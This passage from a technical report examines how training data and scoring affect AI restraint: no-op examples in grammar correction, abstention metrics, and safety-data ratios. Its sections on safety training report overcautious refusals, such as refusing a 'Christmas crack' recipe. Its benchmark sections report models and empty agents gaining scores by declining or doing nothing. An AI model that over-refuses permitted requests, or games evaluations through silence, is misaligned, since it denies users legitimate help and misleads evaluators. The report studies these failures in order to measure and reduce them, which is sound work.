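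Models that control machines can also learn to do nothing, but from pauses in recorded human behaviour rather than from examples added to prevent over-action. A robot may learn by imitating recordings of a person operating it, and the person sometimes pauses to think. If the robot copies the pause, its view doesn't change, so it may pause again and never restart. A driving model can get stuck in a similar way. If a human driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera records ten frames a second, the car remains stopped after 299 of the 300 frames. A model can therefore predict what the driver does in almost all of them from the car's speed alone, and once it has stopped, it may stay stopped even after the light turns green. The robot's developer can usually delete the pauses before training without losing anything useful, but a driving model needs some of the waiting frames to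 learn to stay still while the light is red.

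## How can one tell a shortcut from learned restraint?

Suppose a developer tests proofreading systems on 1,000 texts, of which 100 need correction. A system that never edits gets the 900 good texts right, so its accuracy is 90%. Another system fixes 60 of the flawed texts and spoils 40 good ones, which gives it 920 right answers, or 92%. The first system is useless, yet its accuracy is only two points lower. If the second system had spoiled 70 good texts, its accuracy would have been 89%, below that of the system that never edits.

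Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of text equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of flawed texts fixed + share of good texts left alone)

The do-nothing system scores 50%, and the system that fixes 60 texts and spoils 40 scores about 78%. A system that edits everything, or edits at random, can't score above 50% on average, so a higher score means that the system can tell to some extent which texts need editing. A system with a higher score can still be worse than no system at all. The version that spoils 70 texts scores 76%, but a user who minds a spoiled text as much as a missed error would be better off without it.

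The invented proofreading model from the start of this report has a balanced accuracy of 70% before retraining, 90% after learned restraint, 70% after the threshold shift and 50.5% after collapse. A model that relies on a surface cue also scores 90% on familiar text, so distinguishing it from a model that has learned restraint requires further tests.

### A sequence of tests

The table shows what to expect from each test after retraining.

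| Test | Learned restraint | Threshold shift | Surface cue | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy against the do-nothing baseline | Well above | Usually above | Well above on familiar text | About equal |
| Share of errors missed | No higher than before | Higher | No higher on familiar text | Nearly all |
| Ranking of texts by need for action | Better than before | Same as before | Better on familiar text only | Intact or lost |
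| Forced action | Ability intact | Ability intact | Ability intact | Intact or lost |
| Unfamiliar text | Restraint holds | Same ranking as before | Judgment fails | Still no action |
| Minimal pairs | Mostly both right | Subtle errors missed | Both treated alike | Never acts |

A do-nothing baseline takes a minute to compute, and comparing a corrector with it reveals the worst cases of the shortcut. Missed errors and needless edits still need separate figures, because two correctors can have the same F0.5 but very different recall.

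Another test is to compare the retrained model with the old one after randomly deleting some of the old model's edits. If the retrained model does no better than random deletion, it has only become less active. The old model in the example edited 90 flawed sentences and 50 clean ones, so randomly deleting four ninths of its edits would leave about 50 flawed and 28 clean sentences edited. The threshold shift left 50 flawed and only 10 clean sentences edited, so that model dropped edits selectively.

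The developer can then vary the threshold for acting. This is easy if the model outputs a probability of error. If it only writes text, the developer can calculate the probability that it copies the input exactly and subtract that from one to get the probability of an edit. The texts should be similar in length, because longer ones give the model more chances to depart from the original.

A standard summary of the ranking is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct actions against needless ones at every threshold. It equals the chance that the model gives a higher edit probability to a random flawed text than to a random clean one, counting ties as half. If the model's only evidence is a cue found in 80% of flawed texts and 20% of clean ones, the flawed text ranks higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, so the AUC is 0.80. It stays at 0.80 even if training on 90% no-ops stops the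 model from making any edits. A model that gives every text the same probability has an AUC of 0.5.

If retraining reduces the number of edits but leaves the AUC unchanged, the threshold has probably shifted. A higher AUC means the model has learned something, though it could be a surface cue. After a collapse, the ranking may survive in probabilities too small to detect by sampling. A model that acts once in 50,000 attempts will most likely show no actions in a test of 1,000, so the developer has to read the probabilities directly.

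Forcing a model to act shows whether it has lost an ability or only stopped using it. The silent models in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* had only stopped using it. Forced answers can also show whether a model declines the right questions. Suppose a model chooses to answer 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 (80%) right, and is then forced to answer the other 40. If it gets only 8 of those right, it was declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. If it gets 32 (also 80%) right, its choice of questions was no better than chance.

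Changing the prompt is a gentler version of this test. Che and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of the questions within its knowledge when the prompt didn't offer the option to abstain, but only 51% when it did. Much of the model's apparent caution therefore came from the prompt.

In text editing, the developer can tell the model that a sentence contains an error, or forbid an exact copy. A good correction then shows that the model can still repair errors. It doesn't show that the model can tell whether a sentence has an error, because the developer has already revealed that it does.

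Testing a model on unfamiliar text can show whether it relies on a surface cue. If it may have learned only to leave bookish prose alone, the test should include badly proofread books and corrected learners' essays. A model that learned grammar will edit the books and leave the essays alone, while one that relies on style will do the opposite. The test should also include new kinds of error, because a corrector that has memorised its training examples can do well on familiar spelling errors and miss almost all others. A model may also do worse on unfamiliar text because the text is harder, so the developer should run the old model on it for comparison.

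Minimal pairs control for both difficulty and style. For example, "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat" differ only in the verb. Researchers call a collection of such closely matched cases a contrast set. As in *AgentAbstain*, the model should get credit only if it handles both cases correctly. But if one program generates all the errors, the model may recognise patterns in that program's output, much as some models learned to correct artificial mistakes but not their own.

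### Scores that reward silence

Some benchmarks give a silent model a respectable rank. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions. The prompt told the models to answer only if they were confident. The score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model declining every question would have come fourth. They considered this a rare case, because even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

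The other 33 models would therefore have done better by saying nothing. Che and colleagues warn that if a model answers whenever its confidence passes a threshold and its score is still negative, training it with the same scoring rule will at first push it towards silence.

The best models have since scored well above zero. By September 2026, the top score listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was GPT-6 Astra's 44. A new version of the test in October removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

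Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply an accuracy of about 59%, so it came first by making fewer mistakes. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so declining more questions lowers it. Argon's rank implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The figures don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered, but a forced-answer test would measure this.

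Among small models, one that rarely answers can still outscore the rest. MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, scored −1 on the original test, while other models of about that size scored between −70 and −89. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it achieved this score by declining the vast majority of the questions. In September it had the lowest hallucination rate of any listed model, at 1%. A user then asked on OpenBMB's page for the model whether it was really beating the leading models. The reply was that a small model can get such a result by frequently refusing to answer, and that people should read the result together with the answer rate and accuracy.

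A larger model from the same lab, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, for a score of −12. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Qwen3.5-9B got 16% right but scored −53. This ranking makes sense for a user who can't check the answers, since MiniCPM5-2B gives far fewer wrong ones. But it doesn't reliably show how much the models know, and a model that declined every question would have ranked above both.

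The same problem can affect a composite score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its overall index and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) another 5%. A model that declines every question gets no points for accuracy but all five for not hallucinating. A model that answers every question and gets 40% right, with no partly correct answers, gets four points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating. On this part of the index, a model that answers everything scores higher than one that declines everything only if it gets more than half the questions right.

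### A score that gives silence nothing

Gao and colleagues used a measure called the Rely score to evaluate KARL. With T, U and F for the shares of questions a model gets right, declines and gets wrong,

Rely = (1 − U) × (1 − F) + U × T

A perfect model scores 1. A model that declines everything scores 0, the same as one that gets everything wrong.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. After fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 87.4% of Natural Questions, got 9.3% right and got 3.3% wrong. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives the tuned model 6.0 and the untrained model −21.5. On the Rely score, the tuned model ranks lower, with 0.20 against 0.45.

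Rely has problems of its own, which are easier to see in a simpler form of the formula. Because the three shares add up to 1, it reduces to

Rely = T + U × (1 − U)

The second term is largest when the model declines exactly half the questions, whichever questions those are. A model that answers everything with 40% accuracy scores 0.40. If it declines 30% of the questions at random, its score rises to 0.49, although it has shown no judgment. Good judgment can also lower the score. A model that knows 20% of the answers and declines everything else scores 0.36. If it declined only 50% of the questions and answered the remaining 30% wrong, it would score 0.45.

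Rely can therefore show a collapse, but not whether a model declines the right questions. Publishing all three shares lets readers apply the penalty that suits their use.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Agent benchmarks often check whether a database or website ends up in the right state. If the right result is no change, an agent can pass without reading the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this flaw in τ-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database alone. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o did worse on the airline tasks, passing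 35%.

Such a benchmark should include impossible requests, because agents need to recognise them, but it should report their pass rate separately from that of the other tasks. The empty agent would then pass 100% of the impossible tasks and none of the rest, which would distinguish it from a competent agent. A stricter test could also require the agent to look up the ticket's conditions or tell the customer why it can't change the booking.

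Written answers can have the same weakness. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that the language model grading the answers accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". In their checklist for benchmark developers, they recommend comparing results with simple baselines and investigating odd patterns, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks, which may mean it has found a shortcut.

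Some newer benchmarks give no credit for doing nothing. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that span several online services, tried an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools. It passed none of the 397 validation tasks. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work across business apps, separates objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. According to Artificial Analysis, a task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, and otherwise scores the share of objectives achieved. An agent that does nothing therefore scores zero because it achieves no objectives, even though it breaks no guardrails.

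### Scoring speech and silence separately

For assistants that watch live video, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, score the content of replies, their timing and the assistant's silence separately. The benchmark has 1,060 interactions, and in 69 of them the event the user asked about never happens. For most of the tasks in which something does happen, the scores are:

timing = average over events of 100 × (1 − delay in seconds / 5)

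silence = 100 × (1 − unnecessary replies / number of events)

overall = ½ × (content + harmonic mean of timing and silence)

The timing and silence scores cannot fall below zero, and a missed event gets no timing credit. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is zero if either is zero.

In one video, a traffic light turns green four times. A controller program prompted Qwen3-VL-8B every second to decide whether to speak, and the model replied 104 times. Five replies came too early, four matched the events and 95 were repeats, so the model scored zero for silence. JoyAI-VL, a model built for live interaction, replied three times. One reply came too early, one matched an event and one was a repeat. JoyAI-VL scored 50 for silence but at most 25 for timing, because it missed three of the four events. Both models gave the right answer whenever they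 spoke, so a test of content alone would have rated them equally.

A policy that never speaks scores 6.5 overall, all of it from the 69 interactions in which nothing happens. The silence score alone is less informative because it excludes interactions where the assistant should have spoken but never did. When Song, Yu and colleagues put Claude Opus 5 inside JoyAI-VL's controller, it scored 33.2 for silence, versus 25.9 for JoyAI-VL's own model on the same items. But Opus 5 gave no reply in 41% of the interactions that needed one.

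Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.8 for timing and 10.9 for silence, and JoyAI-VL scored 66.8 and 29.2. People watching the videos live scored 74.7 for silence and 53.6 overall. Some AI agents had higher overall scores than people, but they either saw the whole video in advance or needed about half a minute for each decision. Current video assistants therefore still talk too much on the whole, so they need training that makes them quieter.

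Song, Yu and colleagues also deleted replies at random from four systems. The silence scores rose, but the systems missed more events. When they deleted only the unnecessary replies, the silence score rose to 100 and the timing score stayed the same. On a fixed subset of the test, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score by 32.3 points, with the remaining replies unchanged. Changing VideoLLM-online's response threshold traded timing against silence, much as random deletion did. One setting scored 30.2 for timing and 56.4 for silence, and another scored 51.7 and 18.4.

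Testing a model on finished videos is a poor substitute for testing it live. Song, Yu and colleagues gave eight systems whole videos and asked when they would respond and what they would say. The systems' scores on this test had correlations with their live scores of 0.18 for content, 0.06 for timing and −0.08 for silence. To find out whether an assistant has learned restraint, a developer has to test it second by second, as people will use it.

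The benchmark also contains 53 sets of closely matched moments. In each, the assistant has to count an event, such as an egg going into a bowl, and ignore moments in the same video that look similar but don't complete the event. To pass a set, it must respond in time to at least one real event and stay silent for five seconds after every near miss. LLaVA-OV2, the best open model that Song, Yu and colleagues report on, passed 26.4% of the sets, and JoyAI-VL passed 22.6%.

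One version of Qwen3-VL-8B ran without any video, so it had only the user's instruction to go on. It spoke in 1.4% of the interactions where nothing happened, while JoyAI-VL spoke in 89.9%. The blind model failed all 53 matched sets, although its results on those interactions alone would suggest excellent restraint. A scripted policy that spoke in bursts passed more of the matched sets than Qwen3-VL-8B did with the video, so even a paired test needs simple policies for comparison.

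## How many leave-it-alone examples should the training data contain, and in what order?

Developers of grammar correction systems have answered this question in opposite ways within a decade. As Staruch and colleagues recount, developers used to delete unchanged pairs from their training data. The neural networks of the time learned to correct from scratch and missed too many errors, and in 2018 Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues found that removing the correct sentences raised recall. Modern language models usually overcorrect instead, and *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) still found this problem in models that work from a prompt alone. Developers have therefore started putting the unchanged pairs back.

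Staruch and colleagues measured the effect on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They used the same flawed sentences in each version of the training data and varied only the number of unchanged pairs. About a third of the pairs in their original datasets were unchanged. They raised the share to about 60% by also pairing each corrected sentence with itself.

The last two columns of the table, calculated from precision and recall, show how many edits the model made for every 100 in the human reference.

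| Unchanged pairs in training | Precision | Recall | Edits that match the reference | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 58.8% | 59 | 38 |
| About a third | 69.0% | 57.1% | 57 | 26 |
| About 60% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 53 | 21 |

Putting the original unchanged pairs back removed 12 edits that the annotators hadn't made and lost fewer than two that they had. Adding the extra pairs removed only four more unwanted edits and lost nearly four good ones. F0.5 still rose, from 66.2 to 66.9, because it gives precision more weight than recall. On JFLEG, which tests fluent rewriting as well as correct grammar, the score rose from 58.2 to 58.7 with the original pairs and fell back to 58.2 with the extra ones.

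Reusing corrected sentences also carries a risk, because annotators miss errors. Staruch and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B tidy the spacing in their datasets, and in 6% to 8% of the sentences it also changed something else. They checked samples of these changes by hand and judged 72% to 81% of them necessary, which implies that at least about 5% of the human corrections were incomplete or wrong. Turning such a sentence into an unchanged pair trains the model to leave a real error alone.

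Adding these faulty sentences to the training data as the annotators had left them lowered recall by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points in all three models that Staruch and colleagues tried. Adding the versions that Llama had changed raised recall by up to 0.8 points.

### Correct sentences last

Developers can also change when the model sees the unchanged pairs. In their learning-rate experiment, Staruch and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on flawed sentences first, then on only correct ones in the final part. The table gives the results for all seven learning rates used in that final part, each between 2% and 10% of the earlier rate.

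| Learning rate in the final part | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Other edits per 100 in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 65.9% | 58.2% | 64.2 | 30 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 69.3% | 56.1% | 66.2 | 25 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 70.9% | 53.7% | 66.7 | 22 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 73.6% | 48.7% | 66.8 | 17 |
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 75.8% | 44.9% | 66.7 | 14 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.5% | 40.2% | 65.3 | 12 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 79.7% | 24.8% | 55.3 | 6 |

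The rates of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ gave almost identical F0.5 scores, 66.67 and 66.65, but one model makes 54 of every 100 needed corrections and the other makes 45. Their F1 scores are clearly different, at 61 and 56. If a developer tuned to F0.5 alone, small random variations in training or the test set could decide which model they picked, and users would notice the difference.

At the top of the range, the model dropped edits almost at random. Going from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ removed 40% of its edits, leaving 25 matching edits and six others. Deleting 40% at random would have left about 24 and seven. The two-point rise in precision is therefore weak evidence that the model became more careful.

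The order itself made little difference on the development set, which Staruch and colleagues used to choose between models. The rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ gave almost the same precision and recall as mixing in 60% unchanged pairs from the start. The best result with the new order had an F0.5 of 67.2, compared with 66.9 for the mixture.

Results on the test sets were less consistent. On BEA-test, a collection of learners' writing, the model trained in the new order scored 77.4 and the mixture scored 74.1. The best earlier result that Staruch and colleagues list for a single model was 76.5. For every 100 corrections in the reference, the new order made between six and seven fewer unwanted edits than the mixture, and between two and three fewer good ones. On CoNLL-2014 it made about three fewer unwanted edits and about five fewer good ones, and its F0.5 was 69.2, slightly below the mixture's 69.4. The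 mixture also did better on JFLEG. Neither order is clearly better on these three test sets, so the main advantage of the new order is that a developer can make the model stricter or looser by repeating only the final part of training.

When Staruch and colleagues added the extra unchanged pairs to the first dataset, well before the final part of training, recall at the highest learning rate surprisingly rose from 24.8% to 31.8%. They suggest that the model learns general correction from the early data, while the last dataset sets the balance between precision and recall. Another possible reason is that the model already copies correct sentences confidently by the final part, so its loss on them is lower and that part changes it less.

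### Refusals in safety training

Developers of chat models face a similar choice when they decide how much safety data to include. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a test in which Meta kept about 900,000 examples of helpful replies and varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. As the safety data increased, average safety scores improved and average helpfulness scores stayed level.

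The safety data caused many false refusals only on particular prompts. When trained on all of it, the model wrongly refused eight of roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts, up from one. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%. In one example, the prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The model accepted when trained on half of the safety data. When trained on all of it, the model declined and said that such opinions weren't appropriate in a professional setting.

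In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern with far less data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on 20,000 general examples plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make its replies much less harmful. With 2,000, or 9% of the data, it gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts, which included "Where can I shoot a photo?"

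More recent experiments confirm the risk but show that it depends heavily on what the examples contain. *Refuse without Refusal* combined 1,024 general examples with increasing numbers of safety examples. The safety replies were bare refusals in one version and gave only the reasons for refusing in another. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming wording.

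| Safety examples | Share of training data | Safe prompts answered, bare refusals | Safe prompts answered, reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 71% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 70% |

Adding more bare refusals made the model barely safer, because with just 256 it already complied with only 2% to 3% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts.

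Training on reasons looks most effective in Llama. In the other three models, the same increase in reasons-only examples lowered the share of safe prompts answered by 7 to 11 percentage points. With bare refusals, those models lost 10 to 15 points and Llama lost 32. Reasons therefore reduce the damage from adding many examples, but don't always prevent it.

### Adding examples on the other side

A developer can also keep the refusals and add harmless requests that look harmful, each with a helpful answer. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three training sets of 2,400 examples each, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training.

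| Training set | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmless requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety examples halved the needless refusals and added about two percentage points of unsafe answers. That is much better than choosing at random between the other two models, which would average 15% unsafe answers and 37% needless refusals. This doesn't prove better judgment, because changing the refusal threshold of a single model with fairly good judgment could also beat the random choice.

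To choose the proportions, Li and colleagues tried 15 combinations, with 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 harmless requests. With 1,200 safety examples alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.85% of the harmful validation prompts and refused 12% of the harmless ones. Adding 600 harmless requests changed these rates to 1.45% and 4%, and adding 1,200 changed them to 1.1% and 1.4%. The researchers chose 1,200 of each.

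The evidence for exactly equal numbers is weak. The validation set contained 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and many of the combinations therefore differed by only a few replies. The set was also far too easy, since the model that refused 1.4% of its harmless prompts refused 27.7% on average across five public tests, and 52% on the hardest. Li and colleagues made the harmless validation prompts with the same procedure as the training examples, which probably explains much of the gap.

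### Why the same share gives different results

The ratio of examples changes how likely the model is to refuse by default, but it doesn't teach the model which details of a prompt should affect that decision. With equal numbers of safety and general examples, Llama answered 24% of the safe prompts after training on bare refusals and 71% after training on reasons. If a model can't distinguish a recipe for Christmas crack, a candy, from a recipe for crack cocaine, fewer refusals in training will make it more willing to supply both.

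The quality of the examples matters as well as their number. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 20% of harmful prompts on average. Adding one safety example for every 100 task examples lowered that to 7.5% with random examples from the Aegis dataset, but raised it to 59% with examples from BeaverTails.

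Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. When they selected only harmful requests with refusals, and preferred those where the model's own reply was furthest from a refusal, the same amount of BeaverTails data lowered the rate to 14%. Adding more random BeaverTails examples made the model less safe. Even with Aegis, larger amounts sometimes increased unsafe answers after a small amount had reduced them.

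Models also respond differently to the same data. After training on Li and colleagues' balanced set, Llama had 4.4% unsafe answers and 27.7% needless refusals, while Qwen3.5-9B had 9.7% and 15.9%. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta found that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to be comparably safe. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), matching runs that trained models to refuse political requests produced refusal rates of 83% for a Qwen model and 56% for one called R1.

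In grammar correction also, a learning rate that works for one model may not suit another. Staruch and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the learning rate that had worked best for a smaller model. The larger model scored higher on BEA-test, at 78.7, but on CoNLL-2014 its recall was 47.9%, compared with 51.5% for the smaller model, and its F0.5 was slightly lower. They suspect that the rate made the larger model too strict, and warn that developers need to tune it again for every new model or dataset.

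Published ratios are therefore hard to reuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) got its best results on Qwen2.5-1.5B with two or three toxic prompts for each harmless one that only seemed toxic, whereas Li and colleagues chose a one-to-one ratio. The two methods train the model differently, so the results don't conflict. Some ratios are copied from earlier work, such as the nine general examples for each safety example in *FalseReject* (2025).

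### Choosing a share

A developer can start with how often the no-op is right in actual use. Unlike the makers of live video assistants, who often have to reweight the silence in their recordings, the developer of a proofreader can usually choose how many unchanged pairs to include. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the training data should start with the same share of no-ops as the users' text. Otherwise, Elkan's threshold gives this adjustment:

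odds of a no-op in training = odds of a no-op in use × (harm of a needless action / harm of a missed one)

Suppose 70% of users' sentences need no correction, which gives odds of 7 to 3. If a needless edit is twice as bad as a missed error, the odds in training should be 14 to 3, so 82% of the pairs should be unchanged. For refusals, suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and answering it does 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. Refusals should then make up about 9% of the examples (odds of 100 to 999). That percentage depends almost entirely on the guess of 100, which is a good reason to record the guess.

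The formula is only a starting point, because it assumes that the model's expectations come entirely from this training data. A language model already tends to edit, answer or refuse, and brief fine-tuning may only partly change that.

The next step is to train several versions with shares of clean sentences above and below the starting point. The number of flawed sentences should stay the same, as in Staruch and colleagues' mixing experiment. If the developer removes flawed sentences to make room for clean ones, recall may fall just because the model had less practice correcting. For each version, the developer should measure missed errors and needless edits separately, on text from real users. Repeating some runs will show how much the figures vary by chance.

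The developer can then compare how many unwanted edits each increase prevents with how many good edits it loses. For Gemma 2, the original unchanged pairs prevented about seven unwanted edits for each good one lost, so they were worth including unless a missed error does more than seven times as much harm as an unwanted edit. The extra pairs prevented only 1.2 unwanted edits for each good one lost. A language teacher might still want them, but someone checking a contract for mistakes probably wouldn't.

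The share of leave-it-alone examples doesn't have to be exact if the developer can adjust the model's strictness later. Goto and colleagues do this by changing the number of votes an edit needs, and Karpo and Chernodub got fewer edits from several families of models by putting multiple sentences into one prompt. But if every share leaves too many unnecessary edits or too many missed errors, the developer needs different examples.

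## Does pairing similar cases with opposite answers teach the judgment?

A developer who needs different examples can look for ones that a model can fit only by judging each case. The usual approach is to pair examples, but researchers use "pairing" for two methods.

Paired inputs are minimal pairs used as training examples, such as "Alice have a cat", which needs an edit, and "Alice has a cat", which doesn't. Paired outputs are a better and a worse response to the same input. For "Alice have a cat", the better response corrects the verb, and the worse one might leave the sentence unchanged. Preference training uses paired outputs to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

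Suppose a training set contains 500 minimal pairs like the one about Alice. A model that never edits gets the 500 clean sentences right and the 500 flawed ones wrong, so it scores 50%. A model that edits everything scores the same. If both sentences in a pair contain a surface cue, such as the word "cat", that cue doesn't help the model tell which one needs an edit. To beat 50%, the model has to use something that differs within the pairs.

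Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton demonstrated this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), using a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A small network that saw only the second sentence still got 69% right after training on 500,000 ordinary examples, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues to the answer in them. Kaushik and colleagues then paid workers to rewrite one sentence at a time so that the answer changed, which meant that the same second sentence often appeared with different answers. After training only on rewritten examples, the network got 34.2% right on a test of the same kind, about the same as the 34.6% it would have scored by always naming the most common answer.

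The rewriting has to go in both directions. In a second task, workers rewrote positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. BERT could learn to tell rewritten reviews from originals 77% of the time, but this didn't reveal a review's opinion, because each group was half positive and half negative. Pairs made only by adding errors to clean text don't have this balance, so any trace of the change shows which sentence is flawed.

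### Pairs teach the difference they contain

Pairing worked well on the film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 1,700 reviews plus a rewritten version of each with training on 3,400 ordinary reviews. They tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and the pairs gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 85.3% to 89.4%. Simpler models trained on ordinary reviews had treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one, and training on the pairs removed those associations.

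Later results were less encouraging. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that a model can learn from a pair only the difference its author chose. Suppose the first sentence says that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, and the second says "the two children are eating". A worker can make the second sentence a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every pair changes only the verb, the training gives no sign that numbers matter, and the number looks as irrelevant as any other word that stays the same.

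To test this, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model from Facebook, on 700 examples and their edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. The table shows accuracy on examples made with each kind of edit.

| Training data (1,400 examples) | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with a word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
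| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with a phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on pairs with inserted words taught the model to recognize insertions, but it scored 14 percentage points lower on negation than a model trained on ordinary examples. Pairs with broader edits did less harm. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on pairs with replaced words gave better results than ordinary examples on all five kinds of edit, so narrow pairs don't always do harm. Joshi and He also proved that, in a simplified linear model, pairs can be worse than ordinary data when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

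Pairs can also strengthen a misleading cue. Workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, which made words such as "not" an even better predictor of contradiction. On examples where a negation didn't mean a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% in one test and from 57.5% to 49.6% in another.

A model with more pre-training may gain less from these pairs. On a broader set of sentences, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's, which had more pre-training, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Current models have far more pre-training than either, so the main lesson for their developers is to vary the edits. Joshi and He got better results on new text as they added more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger, looser changes, and in some settings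 these worked better than minimal edits by people.

Training a proofreading model on 500 pairs that differ only in the verb would teach it to check verbs, but not to look for missing articles, which may be the mistake its users make most often.

### Harmless twins for harmful requests

Developers can reduce over-refusal by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one that gets a helpful answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write the harmless requests. In one pair, the harmful request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the harmless one asks how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

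The researchers trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests. Along with the refusals, they used either about 22,000 general examples or just 248 twins. The table gives results on a benchmark in which the harmless requests mirror the harmful ones.

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 20% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning with general examples | 100% | 96% |
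| Fine-tuning with twins | 97% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning with general examples | 100% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with twins | 95% | 18% |

The fine-tuning comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The model trained with general examples refused nearly everything, including 96% of a set of school maths problems. When *Discern Truth from Falsehood* mixed 20,000 general examples with 1,000 refusals, Llama 3 8B still answered 79% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are harder to recognise as harmless than maths problems are.

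The reinforcement-learning rows are better evidence because that model still answered ordinary questions. The twins cut needless refusals by 49 percentage points and correct refusals by only five. But on another set of harmful requests, the share the model didn't refuse rose from 8% to 25%. The twins therefore seem to have improved the model's judgment on the matched requests and made it more willing to answer in general.

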